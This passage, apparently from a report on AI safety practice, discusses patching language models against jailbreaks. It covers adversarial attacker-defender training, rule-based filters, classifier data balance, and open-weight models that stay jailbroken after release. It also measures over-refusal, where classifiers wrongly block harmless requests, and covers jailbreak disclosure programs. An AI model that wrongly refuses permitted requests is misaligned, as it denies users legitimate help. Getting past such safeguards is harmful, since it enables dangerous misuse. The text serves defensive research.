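The last collection contains jailbreaks unlike those the attacking model had learned to write. During training, that model had settled on a few ways of framing a request, which earned rewards but gave the defender little variety to learn from. Two techniques meant to keep the attacks diverse did not fix this. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies or adding outside jailbreaks to the training. Qi and colleagues' results support the second idea, since collecting disguises from outside was one of the most useful parts of their attack program.

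Writing rules one at a time was less effective. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RvB*, had a language model study each successful jailbreak and add rules to a filter, then check the new rules against harmless questions. The filter reached a success rate of 45% with almost no false positives. When the researchers used the same back-and-forth method to repair ten security flaws in a pharmacy management program, the success rate was 90%. The likely reason for the difference is that a software flaw can be removed by changing particular lines of code, while a jailbreak has no equivalent lines to change, so a rule against one doesn't block similar ones.

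### How wrong refusals build up

Each patch can also block some innocent requests. Suppose each of the fifty small patches in the example wrongly blocks 0.02% of innocent conversations, and no two block the same ones. Together they block 1%, or 10,000 a day on a service with a million innocent conversations a day. A single broad patch that wrongly blocked 0.1% would block 1,000. The developer might not notice the combined effect of the small patches, because each patch would block only one conversation on average in a test of 5,000 innocent ones.

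Retraining can cause wrong refusals because the training data are mostly attacks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an input classifier from the startup Astroware AI, describes an early version for which the developers had translated only the harmful examples into other languages. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and rated a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly unsafe. The developers fixed this by pairing harmful examples with harmless ones that shared their topic, vocabulary and language, so that only the intent differed.

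Qi and colleagues measured how much this kind of balance matters. They trained their classifier on harmful and harmless requests in the same disguises, and it passed 80% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It passed 59% when they left the harmless training requests undisguised, and 25% when they removed them. On ordinary questions about everyday physical tasks, the pass rate fell from 98.8% to 58.2%. The unbalanced versions also caught more attacks, so a developer who looked only at the attack success rate would have chosen the worst classifier for users.

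Balanced training does not completely prevent a model from refusing more harmless requests. The defender that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained refused 11.2% of harmless requests from one collection, compared with 0.8% before training. On another collection, the rate rose only from 4.4% to 6.4%. With a competing method, the same model let through 10.3% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks instead of 24.0%, but it refused 18.8% of the harmless requests in the second collection.

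A patch can reduce wrong refusals if it corrects the reason for them. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, for the output classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0*. The first version judged both answers correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. It had mostly learned to judge the prompt, because 98% of the harmful answers in its training data were harmful from the first word, and it could do well without reading further. More data of the same kind would have reinforced this, so the researchers added about 106,000 answers designed around the classifier's mistakes, including many that became harmful only partway through. False positives fell by 38%, and a score that combines missed harm with false positives rose from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100. Astroware now attacks its input and output classifiers together every week and records which of them should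 have stopped each successful attack.

Anthropic's redesign also reduced both missed attacks and false alarms. A classifier that processes the whole exchange has more information, so it can catch more attacks without blocking more harmless requests.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs its own model can patch it for every user at once. But if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can keep a copy that later patches won't change.

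DeepSeek-V4-Pro was still vulnerable to a public jailbreak for the previous version. According to FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, the model refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but answered all of them when testers used the jailbreak, which took about 15 minutes of effort. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

DeepSeek had a chance to train the new model against the public jailbreak before releasing it, but the attack still worked. FAR.AI ran its tests through DeepSeek's own service. The company could still add a filter there, but people who have downloaded the model could keep using the same jailbreak indefinitely.

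A developer that releases a model's weights has to do all its patching before release. Repeatedly attacking and retraining the model before then might help by finding some failures early. But training against reworded prompts doesn't stop someone with the weights from removing the refusal training.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Developers can patch only the failures they know about, and outsiders find many of these. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave (2026) argue that researchers often have no safe way to report what they find. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher, and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

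OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into each company's program and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the companies grade reports by unpublished criteria. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply.

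Google argues that such reporting programs are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. *Rapid Response* supports their view when attacks stay roughly the same, while *The Attacker Moves Second* supports Google's when attackers adapt. Even so, a developer can't make the quick fix without receiving the examples.

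When one jailbreak works on several companies' models, the nondisclosure agreements make it unclear whether a researcher who reports it to one company may warn the others. A jailbreak that one developer has fixed can therefore still work on other companies' models. Anthropic has a program that lets anyone report a jailbreak without signing an agreement and send the report to other affected companies, but it doesn't pay for reports and covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

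Companies may also have a financial reason to leave reports unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a known danger could help people who later sue for negligence. This explains why a company might prefer not to know, but it doesn't prove that any company has ignored a report for that reason.

One proposal is an independent clearinghouse modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify every affected developer at the same time, and let the researcher who reported it publish after developers have had a limited time to fix it. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center, though the tool depends on developers' cooperation.

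The clearinghouse would also publish how long each developer takes to fix a jailbreak. That would be useful, but a quick fix may only block the wording in the report. If the clearinghouse withheld some variants and tested them after each patch, it could also publish an estimate of c, and developers would have less reason to stop after blocking one prompt.

Delaying publication of a failure makes sense only if a fix is coming. FAR.AI tells developers about failures they can patch and shares unpatchable ones with the wider community so that people who run the models know the risk. Attackers can read the same warnings, and waiting will never make it safe to publish a failure in a model that people have already downloaded.
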